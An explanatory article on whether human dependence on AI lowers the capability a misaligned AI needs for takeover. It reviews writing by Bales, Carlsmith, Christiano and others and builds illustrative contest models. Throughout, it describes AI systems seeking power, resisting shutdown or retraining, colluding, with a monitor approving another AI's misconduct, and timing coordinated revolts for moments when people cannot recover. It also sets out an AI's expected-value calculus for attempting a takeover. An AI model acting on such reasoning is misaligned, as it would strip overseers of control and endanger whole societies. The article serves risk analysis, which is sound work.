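# Does human dependence on AI lower the capability needed for an AI takeover?

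## What takeover means, and how societies come to depend on AI

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain, against human wishes, so much power that people can no longer remove or overrule them. Discussion centres on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject. In older accounts, such a system faces a world in which people still do most of the work and run the power stations, banks and armed forces. A second line of writing describes a slower change, in which firms and governments hand that work to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and people end up with little influence even though nobody seized power. The two literatures have mostly developed separately, but both bear on how capable a misaligned AI would have to be to take over a society that already depended on AI.

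### Takeover

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) summarizes the usual argument for why an AI system would seek power. Some future systems will choose actions because they promote a goal. Money, computing hardware and energy help with almost any goal, so a wide range of these systems would have reason to acquire them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. How far a system would go depends on its goal. Bales contrasts a trading program that has to advise on a single stock within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The second program can always use more resources, while the first has almost no use for them. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk, but he assumes that it will in order to ask what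 would follow.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A system with that lead could take over without allies or human carelessness. Much early writing assumed that AI would have something close to this advantage. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that the classic analyses depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, he argues, an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover faces much more complicated trade-offs.

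Takeover, as defined above, also requires less than world domination. People might be unable to remove a system because it would defeat them in a fight or because they could not feed themselves without it. Carlsmith counts attempts to take over the world by a set of AIs as well as by a single one.

### Power gained and power lost

Bales shows that the claim that AI will gain power is separate from the claim that humanity will lose it, and that inferring one from the other requires an argument.

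His case rests on distinguishing two meanings of "power". Power-over is, roughly, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. If one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has by definition lost something, but one party can gain power-to without anyone losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and gain power-to, and the patients gain it too by becoming healthy. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns power-to, because the capacity to get things done helps with almost any goal. So an argument that AI will gain power, and that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, uses "power" to mean power-to in the first claim and power-over in the second.

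Bales then separates three things that "human disempowerment" could mean. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who drills the team with its consent and for its own good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can occur without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans are disenfranchised but barely incapacitated, because they keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way and give humans no say in it.

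Bales needs further premises to conclude that powerful AI would dominate humans, and two of them matter a good deal for a society that depends on AI. The first is that AI capabilities fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A system below the zone cannot control people, and a system above it has no strong reason to, because it has little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. The second premise is that force serves the AI better than trade. Bales doubts that this holds in general, because people would retaliate against an AI that used force, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and would use whatever AI systems they still controlled to help them. If several AI systems were competing, people might also ally with some against others.

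These deterrents depend on people still being able to retaliate. If people have given up the means of shutting a system down, or would suffer too much by using them, the AI risks less by using force. On the other hand, where AI already does all the valuable work, human labour is no longer worth seizing, which removes one motive for domination. Bales does not claim to settle the matter. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts very strong assumptions about AI's capabilities and goals, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

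### Gradual disempowerment

Near the start of his paper Bales mentions, and sets aside, a different route: people might deploy AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer. Something close to this is the subject of the literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Paul Christiano had sketched a related scenario in 2019. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked the idea out at length, in an argument built on six claims:

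1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary, because none of these systems could run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI supplies the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
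4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failure in the others more likely.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several of them together, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

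Kulveit and colleagues use "fairly well" to mean that what institutions deliver has some connection to what people want, and that AI could cut that connection. The phrase does not mean that present institutions are just.

The argument's main new idea is that people have influence over a government because it needs them. Voters can dismiss a government, but its conduct also depends on needing its people for other things. A state that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and in work. A state that relies on soldiers and police has to give orders they will carry out. In a crisis they may refuse, and workers can stop working. These pressures apply even to rulers who don't care about their people. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which draw most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and so need their citizens' taxes less,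 as a partial indication of what happens when the need weakens. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a state that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, what politics might be like for ordinary citizens in such a state. If people's only income is a universal payment from the government, they can improve their position only by persuading the government to pay their group more. He suggested that many citizens would become something like full-time activists and feel they had no choice about it.

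The fifth claim made by Kulveit and colleagues is that when people lose influence over the economy, politics or culture, they also become less able to use the other two to regain it. Voters who were losing their jobs could elect a government that protected them, for instance, or public opinion could turn against firms that dismissed their staff. But the firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies and attitudes let them grow richer still. AI also gives states more influence over what people read, watch and believe, which makes it harder for people to organise. Competition adds pressure at every level, since decision-makers who accept the disadvantages of keeping humans in the loop lose ground to those who do not.

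The paper offers a chain of reasoning supported by historical analogies. Its central mechanism is hard to test because no society has yet run without needing most of its people. Rentier states are suggestive evidence at best, since they still employ human soldiers and officials, and even a misgoverned oil state is very different from a society in which humans command nothing.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that states may stop serving citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power could then concentrate among a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But he sees little argument that this group would lose power too. If AI systems do what their owners tell them, it is hard to see how the people who lead the state and the top AI companies would lose control. This is a serious gap in the case that everyone would be disempowered,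 which Kulveit and colleagues intend to hold even if AI developers solve the alignment problem. However, Davidson expressly leaves misaligned AI out of his objection. If he is right and a few people end up directing an economy and a state that AI runs for them, their position will depend on the systems remaining obedient, and most of the population that might once have resisted a takeover will no longer have the means to do so.

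### Irrelevance, deskilling and dependence on infrastructure

The word "dependence" covers at least three different losses, and they would help a hostile AI in different ways.

Economic irrelevance means that nobody needs a person's work any more. For example, a freelance translator's French may be as good as ever, but if her clients now use software, she has lost her income and, less visibly, the ability to put pressure on anyone by refusing to work. A generous state payment would replace the income without restoring the leverage. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about this loss of leverage.

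Deskilling means that people lose skills they once had, or that a new generation never learns them. A driver who has followed a phone's directions for ten years may get lost in his own city when the battery dies, even if he drives for a living. Researchers have begun to measure such losses in some professions. These losses matter in a takeover because switching off a hostile system helps only if somebody can do its work afterwards.

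People can become dependent on AI-run infrastructure even when they are employed and skilled. Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to forecast demand, place orders and route lorries. If the software stops, the shelves empty within days, even though the staff can count tins and the drivers can drive, because no person has the list of what should go where and suppliers accept orders only through the same system. The chain no longer has a working alternative to the software. The software also has what security engineers call access, meaning the systems, permissions and resources that people have already given it so that it can operate.

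When AI replaces workers, their skills can be lost too. A firm that no longer needs translators stops training them, and a generation later few people can check the translations. But jobs and skills are not always lost together, and the remedies differ. Legislation could restore incomes quickly if the political will existed, but retraining a profession takes years, and a manual ordering system is useful only if somebody has maintained it. Evidence that AI has made a million people redundant is therefore not enough to show that a million people could not cope without it.

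### Whether dependence changes what a takeover requires

Two hypothetical societies face the same misaligned AI. In the intact society, people still do most of the essential work and can run the essential systems themselves. In the dependent society, AI runs most of those systems, and people have lost much of the skill, income and position they would need to replace it. Could an AI too weak to overpower the intact society still take over the dependent one?

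Bales gives three reasons why AI systems could be well placed to acquire power: they may be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they may be more numerous, and humans may voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. Only the first is about how capable the systems are. If people hand over enough power, a takeover could require less capability. Carlsmith uses the term "vulnerability condition" for a situation in which unrestricted AI systems would have a real chance of succeeding if they sought power. That definition is broad enough to include situations where less capable systems would have such a chance because people had already handed them power.

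*Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts the slow loss of influence with sudden takeover, and mostly leaves open how one would affect the other. One of the paper's co-authors has since agreed in discussion that the relationship needs more explanation. The co-author added that gradual disempowerment is of interest in good part because it seems to raise the risk of takeover, much as a race between AI developers does, though in a more general way. The paper did not argue for this link, so the claim should be given the weight of one author's considered opinion.

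There are three views on whether dependence lowers the capability needed for a takeover. Some argue that it does, because people have already given AI systems the access that an attacker would otherwise have to gain, and can no longer do without those systems. Others argue that only capability matters, because a system able to outwit its overseers and hold on to power could acquire any access it lacked, and a system unable to do so would fail whether or not society depended on AI. Sceptics of both views argue that dependence makes takeover no easier, because a society that runs on many AI systems can have them watch one another, and because people can keep physical means of control however much work they hand over.

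## Comparing the capability needed in an intact and a dependent society

A society's takeover threshold is the least capability at which AI systems acting together would have a given chance, such as 50%, of succeeding in a takeover attempt. An intact and a dependent society can be compared by their thresholds for the same chance of success. Nobody has measured this threshold, and it may be impossible to measure, but a small model shows which quantities it depends on and why people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about the danger.

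*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, argues that the success of a bid for power depends on both the AI's absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. The model therefore needs to include those constraints and opposition as well as the AI. The report adds that future systems would probably operate in a world importantly different from that of 2021. Dependence on AI is one way the world could differ.

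### A contest between AI and people

Economists describe struggles of this kind with a contest success function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. Gordon Tullock's version, from his work on how interest groups compete for favours from government, is the most familiar. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits are contests too. Applied to a takeover, Tullock's formula is:

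p = A^m / (A^m + R^m)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, A is the strength of the AI systems, and R is the resistance people can muster. The exponent m sets how much greater strength improves a side's odds of winning. With m = 1, a side twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three, and with m = 2 it wins four times in five. Equal sides have even chances whatever m is. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as it is in Frederick Lanchester's equations of military combat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a related formula to model a race between two countries, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory once technological uncertainty disappears.

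The strength A has two parts, capability c and access a, and the model multiplies them:

A = c × a

Capability is what the systems can do in any setting, such as planning, writing software or persuading people, while access is what people have already given them. With enough access, a less capable system may get further than a more capable one that lacks it. Hirshleifer notes that one could weight each side's effort by a coefficient for its effectiveness, and access serves as that coefficient here. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also separate access from capability, because the same model can carry different risks in an isolated test environment than in a setting where it uses tools and contributes to important decisions.

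The attempt has an even chance when c × a equals R, so the capability needed for a 50% chance, written c*, is R/a.

The numbers here are illustrative and have no units, and only their ratios matter. In the intact society, R = 100 and a = 1, so the threshold is 100. In the dependent society, people have handed over four times as much access, so a = 4, and have lost much of their ability to resist, so R = 40. The threshold there is 10.

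| Society (all values illustrative) | Access a | Human resistance R | Loyal AI defenders D | Capability needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dependent | 4 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Dependent, with some defenders | 4 | 40 | 160 | 50 |
| Dependent, with more defenders | 4 | 40 | 360 | 100 |
| Dependent, with many defenders | 4 | 40 | 560 | 150 |

Without defenders, the threshold in the dependent society is a tenth of that in the intact one. Greater access lowers it by a factor of 4 and weaker resistance by a factor of 2.5. Resistance can weaken even when nobody loses formal power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but has no workable way to operate without it.

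The change makes the most difference for systems of middling capability. With m = 2, a group of AI systems with a capability of 30 would have about an 8% chance of taking over the intact society and a 90% chance of taking over the dependent one.

These results follow from the chosen numbers, so they are not evidence that dependence lowers the threshold in reality. In the model, dependence lowers the threshold only if access grows by a larger factor than resistance. If automation made a society so rich and well equipped that R rose to 400, quadrupling the AI's access would leave the threshold unchanged at 100. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the view that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, because a limited system can occupy a critical role, but they say this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe.

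### When other AI systems defend people

A society that runs on AI may also have AI systems that stay loyal and help stop a takeover. If these systems have strength D and fight alongside people as a single side, the threshold becomes (R + D)/a. In the dependent society, D = 360 restores the threshold to the intact level of 100, and a larger D raises it further. At D = 360, people supply only 40 of the 400 units of resistance, so they have to trust AI systems to stay loyal for nine-tenths of their protection.

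Coordination among the defenders also matters. Hirshleifer gives Tullock's formula for contests with many parties, which raises each party's strength to the power m before adding the results. When m is above 1, dividing the defence weakens it. Suppose m = 2 and the loyal systems form ten equal groups that each resist alone. They would need a combined strength of about 1,260 to give the same protection that 360 gives when all the defenders work together.

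Disloyalty weakens the defence even more. With m = 2 again, attackers with a capability of 50 in the dependent society have a 20% chance of success against people and 360 units of loyal AI. If half of the AI stands aside, the chance rises to about 45%, and if that half joins the attack, it rises to about 75%. The last increase is large because AI that defects both weakens the defence and strengthens the attack.

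A fixed D is also unrealistic, because the loyal systems would probably improve along with the disloyal ones. Suppose instead that D grows in proportion to capability, with D = d × c. The threshold is then R/(a − d). With R = 40 and a = 4, the threshold is 20 when d = 2 and 100 when d = 3.6. If d is 4 or more, the attackers never get an even chance, however capable AI becomes, because every advance helps the defence at least as much as it helps them. In this version of the model, the share of AI power that stays loyal matters more than the general level of AI capability. That share depends on whether many AI systems would act together or check one another.

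### Being able to succeed and having a reason to try

An AI that could take over might still have no reason to try. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI deciding whether to confront overseers who might shut it down, but assumes for simplicity that confrontation always succeeds. The model therefore leaves out the chance of failure, which is what makes the decision hard for an AI near the capability threshold for takeover.

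In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out a framework that accounts for the possibility of failure. He compares an AI's best option that involves going rogue with its best option that does not, and identifies four attitudes that decide between them. "Non-rogue satisfaction" is how good the AI considers the non-rogue option. "Ambition" is how much it values the power it would win, and "inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win that power. "Failure aversion" is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

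His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She would get about $10 million if it worked, and she puts her chances at 50-50. But she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under another name. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her present job, and how much she fears being caught.

One can turn this into a rough calculation. Let S be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of the best peaceful option. The AI has reason to try if

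pS + (1 − p)F > B

which is the same as requiring p to exceed (B − F)/(S − F). With the illustrative values S = 100, F = −50 and B = 20, the AI needs a chance of success above 0.47.

Dependence could also raise the capability needed. An AI that already manages much of the economy can pursue many aims without a fight, so its peaceful option may be better than it would be in the intact society. If B rises to 60 in the dependent society, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.73. With m = 2, this raises the capability needed there from about 9 to about 17, still far below the 94 or so needed in the intact society, where B = 20. To cancel the effect of greater access and weaker resistance, B would have to be about 98, almost the value of success.

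Dependence may also make failure less bad for the AI. If hospitals and power stations cannot run without a system, people may hesitate to shut it down after a failed revolt. Raising F from −50 to 0 while keeping B at 60 lowers the chance of success the AI needs to 0.6 and the capability it needs to about 12. A rewarding role deters an AI better if people can credibly threaten to take that role away.

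S may also differ between the two societies. Carlsmith notes that taking over a badly damaged world may be worth less to an AI, much as a country gains little from conquering another if it has to destroy the people and infrastructure it wanted. An AI that still needs human miners, engineers and chipmakers would face this problem in the intact society. In a highly automated society, it might take over an economy that keeps running, which would raise S.

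These arguments don't apply to every AI. Carlsmith's account covers systems that make plans, carry them out consistently and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful, not programs like Bales's one-minute stock adviser. Carlsmith also notes that an AI's view of its options depends on its model of the world. An AI that overrates its chances might attack before its capability reaches the threshold and fail, while one that underrates them might wait until its capability is well above the threshold.

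### Local and global, easy and hard, one system or several

In what Carlsmith calls a vulnerability condition, people's safety depends on restricting AI, on the AI's motives, or on both. In the model, restrictions reduce access, a, so holding it to 2 instead of 4 in the dependent society would double the capability threshold from 10 to 20. But restrictions are hard to combine with dependence, because an AI cannot run a power grid without some control over it.

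A vulnerability is local when an AI's rogue act would not seriously risk a full loss of control. Carlsmith's example is an AI that could manipulate its own training to stop developers changing its values, but could not escape or take over the world. A vulnerability is global when a failure of the AI's restrictions and motives would have a more than trivial chance of causing a full loss of control. Dependence can turn a local vulnerability into a global one. An AI that resists retraining is a much larger problem if it also runs payments, ports and power stations than if it only drafts advertisements.

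Carlsmith also separates "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from "non-easy" power-seeking, which has a real chance of success but not a very high one. Someone who might get away with robbing the local drug store still has a reason not to try, because they could get caught. That reason disappears when success is nearly certain. In the formula, as p approaches 1, the condition for trying becomes S > B, so an AI needs only to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith adds that an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions do not block.

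Systems with a capability of 30 have an 8% chance of taking over the intact society, which gives an attempt an expected value of about −38, far below the peaceful option at 20. In the dependent society, their chance is 90% and the expected value is 85, which is higher than even the improved peaceful option at 60. In this illustration, the same systems would choose the peaceful option in the intact society and attempt a takeover in the dependent one, with no change in their abilities or in how they value success and failure.

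That example assumes that the systems act as one. Carlsmith counts each running copy of a model as a separate AI, and asks whether one could take over alone or several would have to go rogue. Several AIs might coordinate, for example when an AI that should be monitoring another approves its misconduct. They might also go rogue independently, but then anyone proposing this scenario has to explain why they all did so within a short enough period that people couldn't correct the first failure before the next began.

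This makes a large difference in the model, because access in a dependent society may be spread over many systems. If four rivals each held a quarter of it, one acting alone would have a = 1 and a threshold of 40, even if the other three did nothing to help people. Cooperating would provide the missing access, but systems with different goals would have to share the power they gained. If two partners split it equally, each would have S = 50. With B = 20, they would need a 70% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, and with B = 60, even certain success would not be enough. Copies of one model that share a goal avoid this loss, though Carlsmith points out that each copy could instead want power for itself.

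Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a situation in which one superintelligent AI could take over by itself. He is optimistic largely because other powerful AI systems would help to restrain it, but relying on them creates the risk that they might join together or go rogue separately. He therefore expects some kind of global vulnerability to be much harder to avoid, and considers it the likely result of the present path to superintelligence. He does not claim that a takeover would follow.

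### How far to trust the comparison

The model measures capability and resistance on a single scale, and no such scale exists. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same difficulty with what they call the capability-control gap:

G = C_AI − C_control

The first term is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. The second is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap is a way to organise questions and can't be calculated. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Even on a common scale, a widening gap might leave a safe margin, and a constant gap might have been unsafe from the start.

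They also warn that a total score can hide a single fatal weakness. This applies to R. A country might have an excellent army and well-stocked food reserves and still be unable to stop an AI that had corrupted its payment system. In the contest formula, the army would make up for the payment system, but in a real crisis it might not.

Multiplying capability by access (a) causes a different problem, because the formula then makes takeover impossible whenever a is zero, however capable the AI is. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying risk factors without a specific justification, partly because an AI with no tools can still influence the people who read its output. To account for that influence, the model must set a above zero for any AI that people consult.

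The ratio formula is a modelling choice with some theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that the family of functions it belongs to can be derived in four ways, including from axioms and from random variation in performance. Hirshleifer argued, however, that outcomes may depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio, especially where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires. A conflict between people and AI could easily have those features. His formula gives the same 50% thresholds, 100 in the intact society and 10 in the dependent one, because equal sides still have equal chances, but it changes the other thresholds. For a 90% chance, the ratio formula with m = 2 requires a capability of 300 in the intact society and 30 in the dependent one. The difference formula, with its steepness parameter at 0.04 (a value Hirshleifer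 uses in his examples), requires about 155 and 24. It also gives an AI with no capability at all a 17% chance against the dependent society, which is hard to believe. Dependence lowers the required capability under both formulas, but the size of the reduction depends on which one is used.

The most serious doubt is whether a, R and D can vary independently of each other and of capability. The comparison gave each society a fixed level of access, but a capable AI might gain access through hacking or persuasion. If AI systems in the intact society could raise a from 1 to 4 in this way, the threshold there would fall from 100 to 25, and most of the gap between the two societies would close. If capability also grew very quickly, AI might cross both thresholds too quickly for the difference between them to matter. Human resistance also might not decline as access grows. A society that handed over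 its power grid but kept trained crews and manual controls could have a = 4 with R still at 100, which again gives a threshold of 25.

Other formal models have the same weakness. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, gains bargaining power, and can hurt people more in a conflict while suffering less itself. The paper states that these are assumptions, not results. If AI still needed people, for instance to build and maintain its hardware, more capability would not bring all those advantages at once.

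The three views on dependence differ on how the variables change. Those who think dependence lowers the threshold expect *a* to rise and *R* to fall. Those who think capability alone determines whether a takeover succeeds expect *a* to rise with *c*, and *c* to exceed any realistic *R*. Those who doubt both views expect *D* to grow with automation, or *R* not to fall.

Evidence can bear on each variable separately. R depends on how long people could manage without the automated systems and on whether they could still cut the power, occupy a building or refuse an order. The concentration of AI infrastructure affects a, because one compromised supplier or update channel might give an attacker access to thousands of systems at once. Past conquests of centralized and distributed societies offer a rough guide to how much an attacker gains by capturing the centre. The record of AI systems colluding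 with or exposing one another bears on D. An AI that could extract concessions by withholding essential services might not need to win outright, because people might stop resisting while they still could.

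## The case that dependence lowers the threshold

The best-known argument that dependence makes takeover easier comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a failure that comes after AI has spread through the economy and the state, when people can no longer recover if many systems turn on them at once. He thought this more likely than a malicious system surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage. Later writers have since described how people lose the ability to respond and why they might let that happen.

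### Waiting until people cannot recover

Part I of Christiano's post describes a scenario in which AI systems get very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, but not nearly as good at the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime. In this scenario, human reasoning gradually loses its effect on where society is going. Part II adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

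Developers could produce such a system without meaning to. They train a model by trying out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Once some of these candidates understand the world, one that seeks influence will also score well, because that is how a system gets influence. Its scores then look just like those of a system whose only goal is to do its job. If people respond by giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they reward seeming trustworthy. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. Influence-seeking is more likely to emerge because many different goals would lead a system to it. But training changes a model a little at a time, and the model might settle on good behaviour before its influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to raise its scores. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems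 would appear by default.

For a long time these systems would behave well, selling useful services and giving sensible policy advice, and only a few would fail in obvious ways. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that seizes resources to stop people decommissioning it. People could still deal with failures of that size, so a system that wanted to keep its influence would have good reason to avoid them.

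A system's incentives change once people can no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many automated systems fail or defect in the same period because they share a cause. While people can still restore order, a system that defects loses its position when they do. Once they can't, it may gain more by securing influence in the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. The system doesn't have to become any cleverer for this to happen. In the contest model, *a* has risen and *R* has fallen while *c* has stayed the same.

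Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A society's ability to recover fluctuates around its long-term trend, so it will probably first fall below the critical level during a temporary dip. In the model's dependent society, with R = 40 and a = 4, a war that tied up half of people's resistance would cut the threshold from 10 to 5. With m = 2, AI systems with a capability of 6 would have about a 26% chance of success in peacetime and 59% during the war.

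The shock could also start the failures if a few automated systems respond badly to it and the disturbance they cause pushes others into conditions unlike any in their training. Frightened people could make mistakes too. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on automated systems.

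He also describes a version without visible catastrophe. As police forces, government offices and armies become more automated, leaders' control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day military commanders issue an order and it isn't carried out. They panic and try to respond, but their response relies on the same systems and also fails. The AI doesn't need to be able to defeat the army in this version because it already operates it.

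In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that Christiano's wording led people to imagine a takeover without robot armies, when the AI systems would end up controlling all the military force that mattered. Christiano accepted that robot armies were an important part of Part II, but he thought failure would come before such an army could beat a united humanity, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". Shulman agreed that AI could act earlier because humanity is not united. In this exchange Christiano comes close to stating the threshold claim, that AI systems could take over without being able to defeat people at their strongest, because people would be weaker than that when the attempt came.

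The argument assumes, as Christiano acknowledges, that people deploy AI broadly before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. If progress is fast enough, he expects events to look more like the traditional picture, with the same basic problems playing out inside a single AI laboratory. Even in his scenario, he expects AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technology accelerates extremely rapidly, so dependence might make the difference only for a brief period.

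### Takeover as a revolt

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Christiano asked his audience to imagine AI systems that run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most of the world's code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. In this scenario, few people understand the most important fields well, so people judge an AI's decisions mainly by the results and leave most monitoring of AI to other AI.

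Christiano said that if all the AI systems in that world wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He did not regard this as the controversial part of his argument, because he thought it would also hold in good futures, where people reach that position only once they are confident that the systems would not try. By contrast, he thought that if every system trained with deep learning had turned on people at the time of the talk, people would probably have been all right, though he said this was not totally obvious and depended on how cleverly the systems failed.

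An audience member asked whether society was already this dependent on technology, since a failure of the power grid could kill a large part of humanity. Christiano replied that he was concerned with AI systems produced in a certain way that might all develop the same problem. Dependence on a technology is dangerous in his sense only if the technology might act against its users in a coordinated way, which electrical transformers and water pumps will not do.

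Christiano compared the AI systems to people considering a revolt or coup. A system that expects the others to stay loyal will stay loyal too, because they would crush a lone rebel, but nothing deters a system that expects the others to rebel. Both patterns can sustain themselves. A society could shift from loyalty to rebellion through a shock such as a war, through a cascade in which each defection makes the next look safer, or through systems telling one another that it is time to rebel. Christiano argued that human control becomes less stable as a joint takeover becomes easier.

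Suppose people could keep control as long as fewer than half of the AI systems defected. A system considering rebellion would need to expect about half of the others to join it. If people depended on AI so heavily that they could not survive losing a tenth of the systems, it would need to expect only about a tenth to join. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate why dependence matters to Christiano even when no single AI could take over alone.

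Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, questioned the incentives in the original story. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police each other and make catastrophes less likely. The world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make such a day likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that influential systems might expect people to unite eventually and take their influence back, or might see a catastrophe as a chance to seize what humans still owned. He cited the Warlord Era in early twentieth-century China, when many military commanders became independent rulers without any strong agreement among them. Ngo thought coordinating a catastrophe would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if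 each had as much as a country.

Ngo's objection weakens the claim that inability to recover is enough to change the systems' incentives. A system that already benefits from the existing order would also need a reason to prefer disorder.

Christiano's talk offers another reason to doubt that small failures would give people enough warning. Training an AI system to stop misbehaving may teach it to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. Christiano did not know which it would learn. If it learned the second, people who corrected every small failure would see fewer and fewer of them, and might take that as a reason to hand over more work. He described the talk's conclusions as speculative and put their probability at tens of percent, short of "very likely".

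### How people lose the ability to respond

Christiano's story assumes that people would let themselves reach a point where they could not recover. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) offer an explanation in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*. They define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. Their main example is a city where organised criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police. Each success makes the next one easier, and the criminals never have to defeat the whole police force in a fight.

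They divide the capacity to respond into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do about it. A spy can damage this capacity by tampering with an intelligence service's information. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the plan. A country loses some of this capacity when an enemy bombs its semiconductor factories. Coordination capacity is the ability to work together, which political polarisation can destroy even when most people recognise the problem.

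Dependence on AI could weaken people's ability to notice that a system is misbehaving, to do its work without it, and to coordinate a response. For example, if a port's scheduling software began to favour some cargo without being instructed to, even skilled harbour staff might not notice, because the only reports they see come from the software. If they did notice, they might no longer know how to assign berths by hand. And if they wanted to act together with other ports, they might have to arrange it over a network that the same AI manages.

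The essay also compares a weakened society to a patient with HIV, whose damaged immune system makes otherwise minor infections fatal. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt observe that disempowerment is usually broad in this way, so a society that can no longer respond to one threat becomes vulnerable to others. A hostile AI would then not have to cause the crisis it exploited.

Spirals also tend to become irreversible well before they end. A cult member may become too isolated to leave long before the cult has taken everything from her. People might similarly lose the contest with AI while they still held most of their offices and property, because containing the problem would by then take more power than they had left. This partly answers the common objection that people would stop a bad situation once it became bad enough.

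The paper acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work like this. Its examples illustrate the pattern well, but they were chosen because they fit it. Cities have also broken the power of criminal gangs, and doctors can now control HIV, so the examples don't show how often a spiral runs to its end.

### Why people might not stop

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that people could see their dependence on AI growing and still find no good moment to reverse it. In the process it describes, AI systems start by writing emails and go on to manage departments and supply chains. Business then moves so fast that people can keep up only by using more AI, which increases their dependence.

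Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, after a while, nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. People have lost the skills they would need to take over, and switching the systems off would do more and more harm because everyone now relies on them for their livelihood. Similarly, a country that withdrew AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to countries that had not. Each decision along the way looks sensible and saves time or money, but together these decisions lead people to lose control without any coup.

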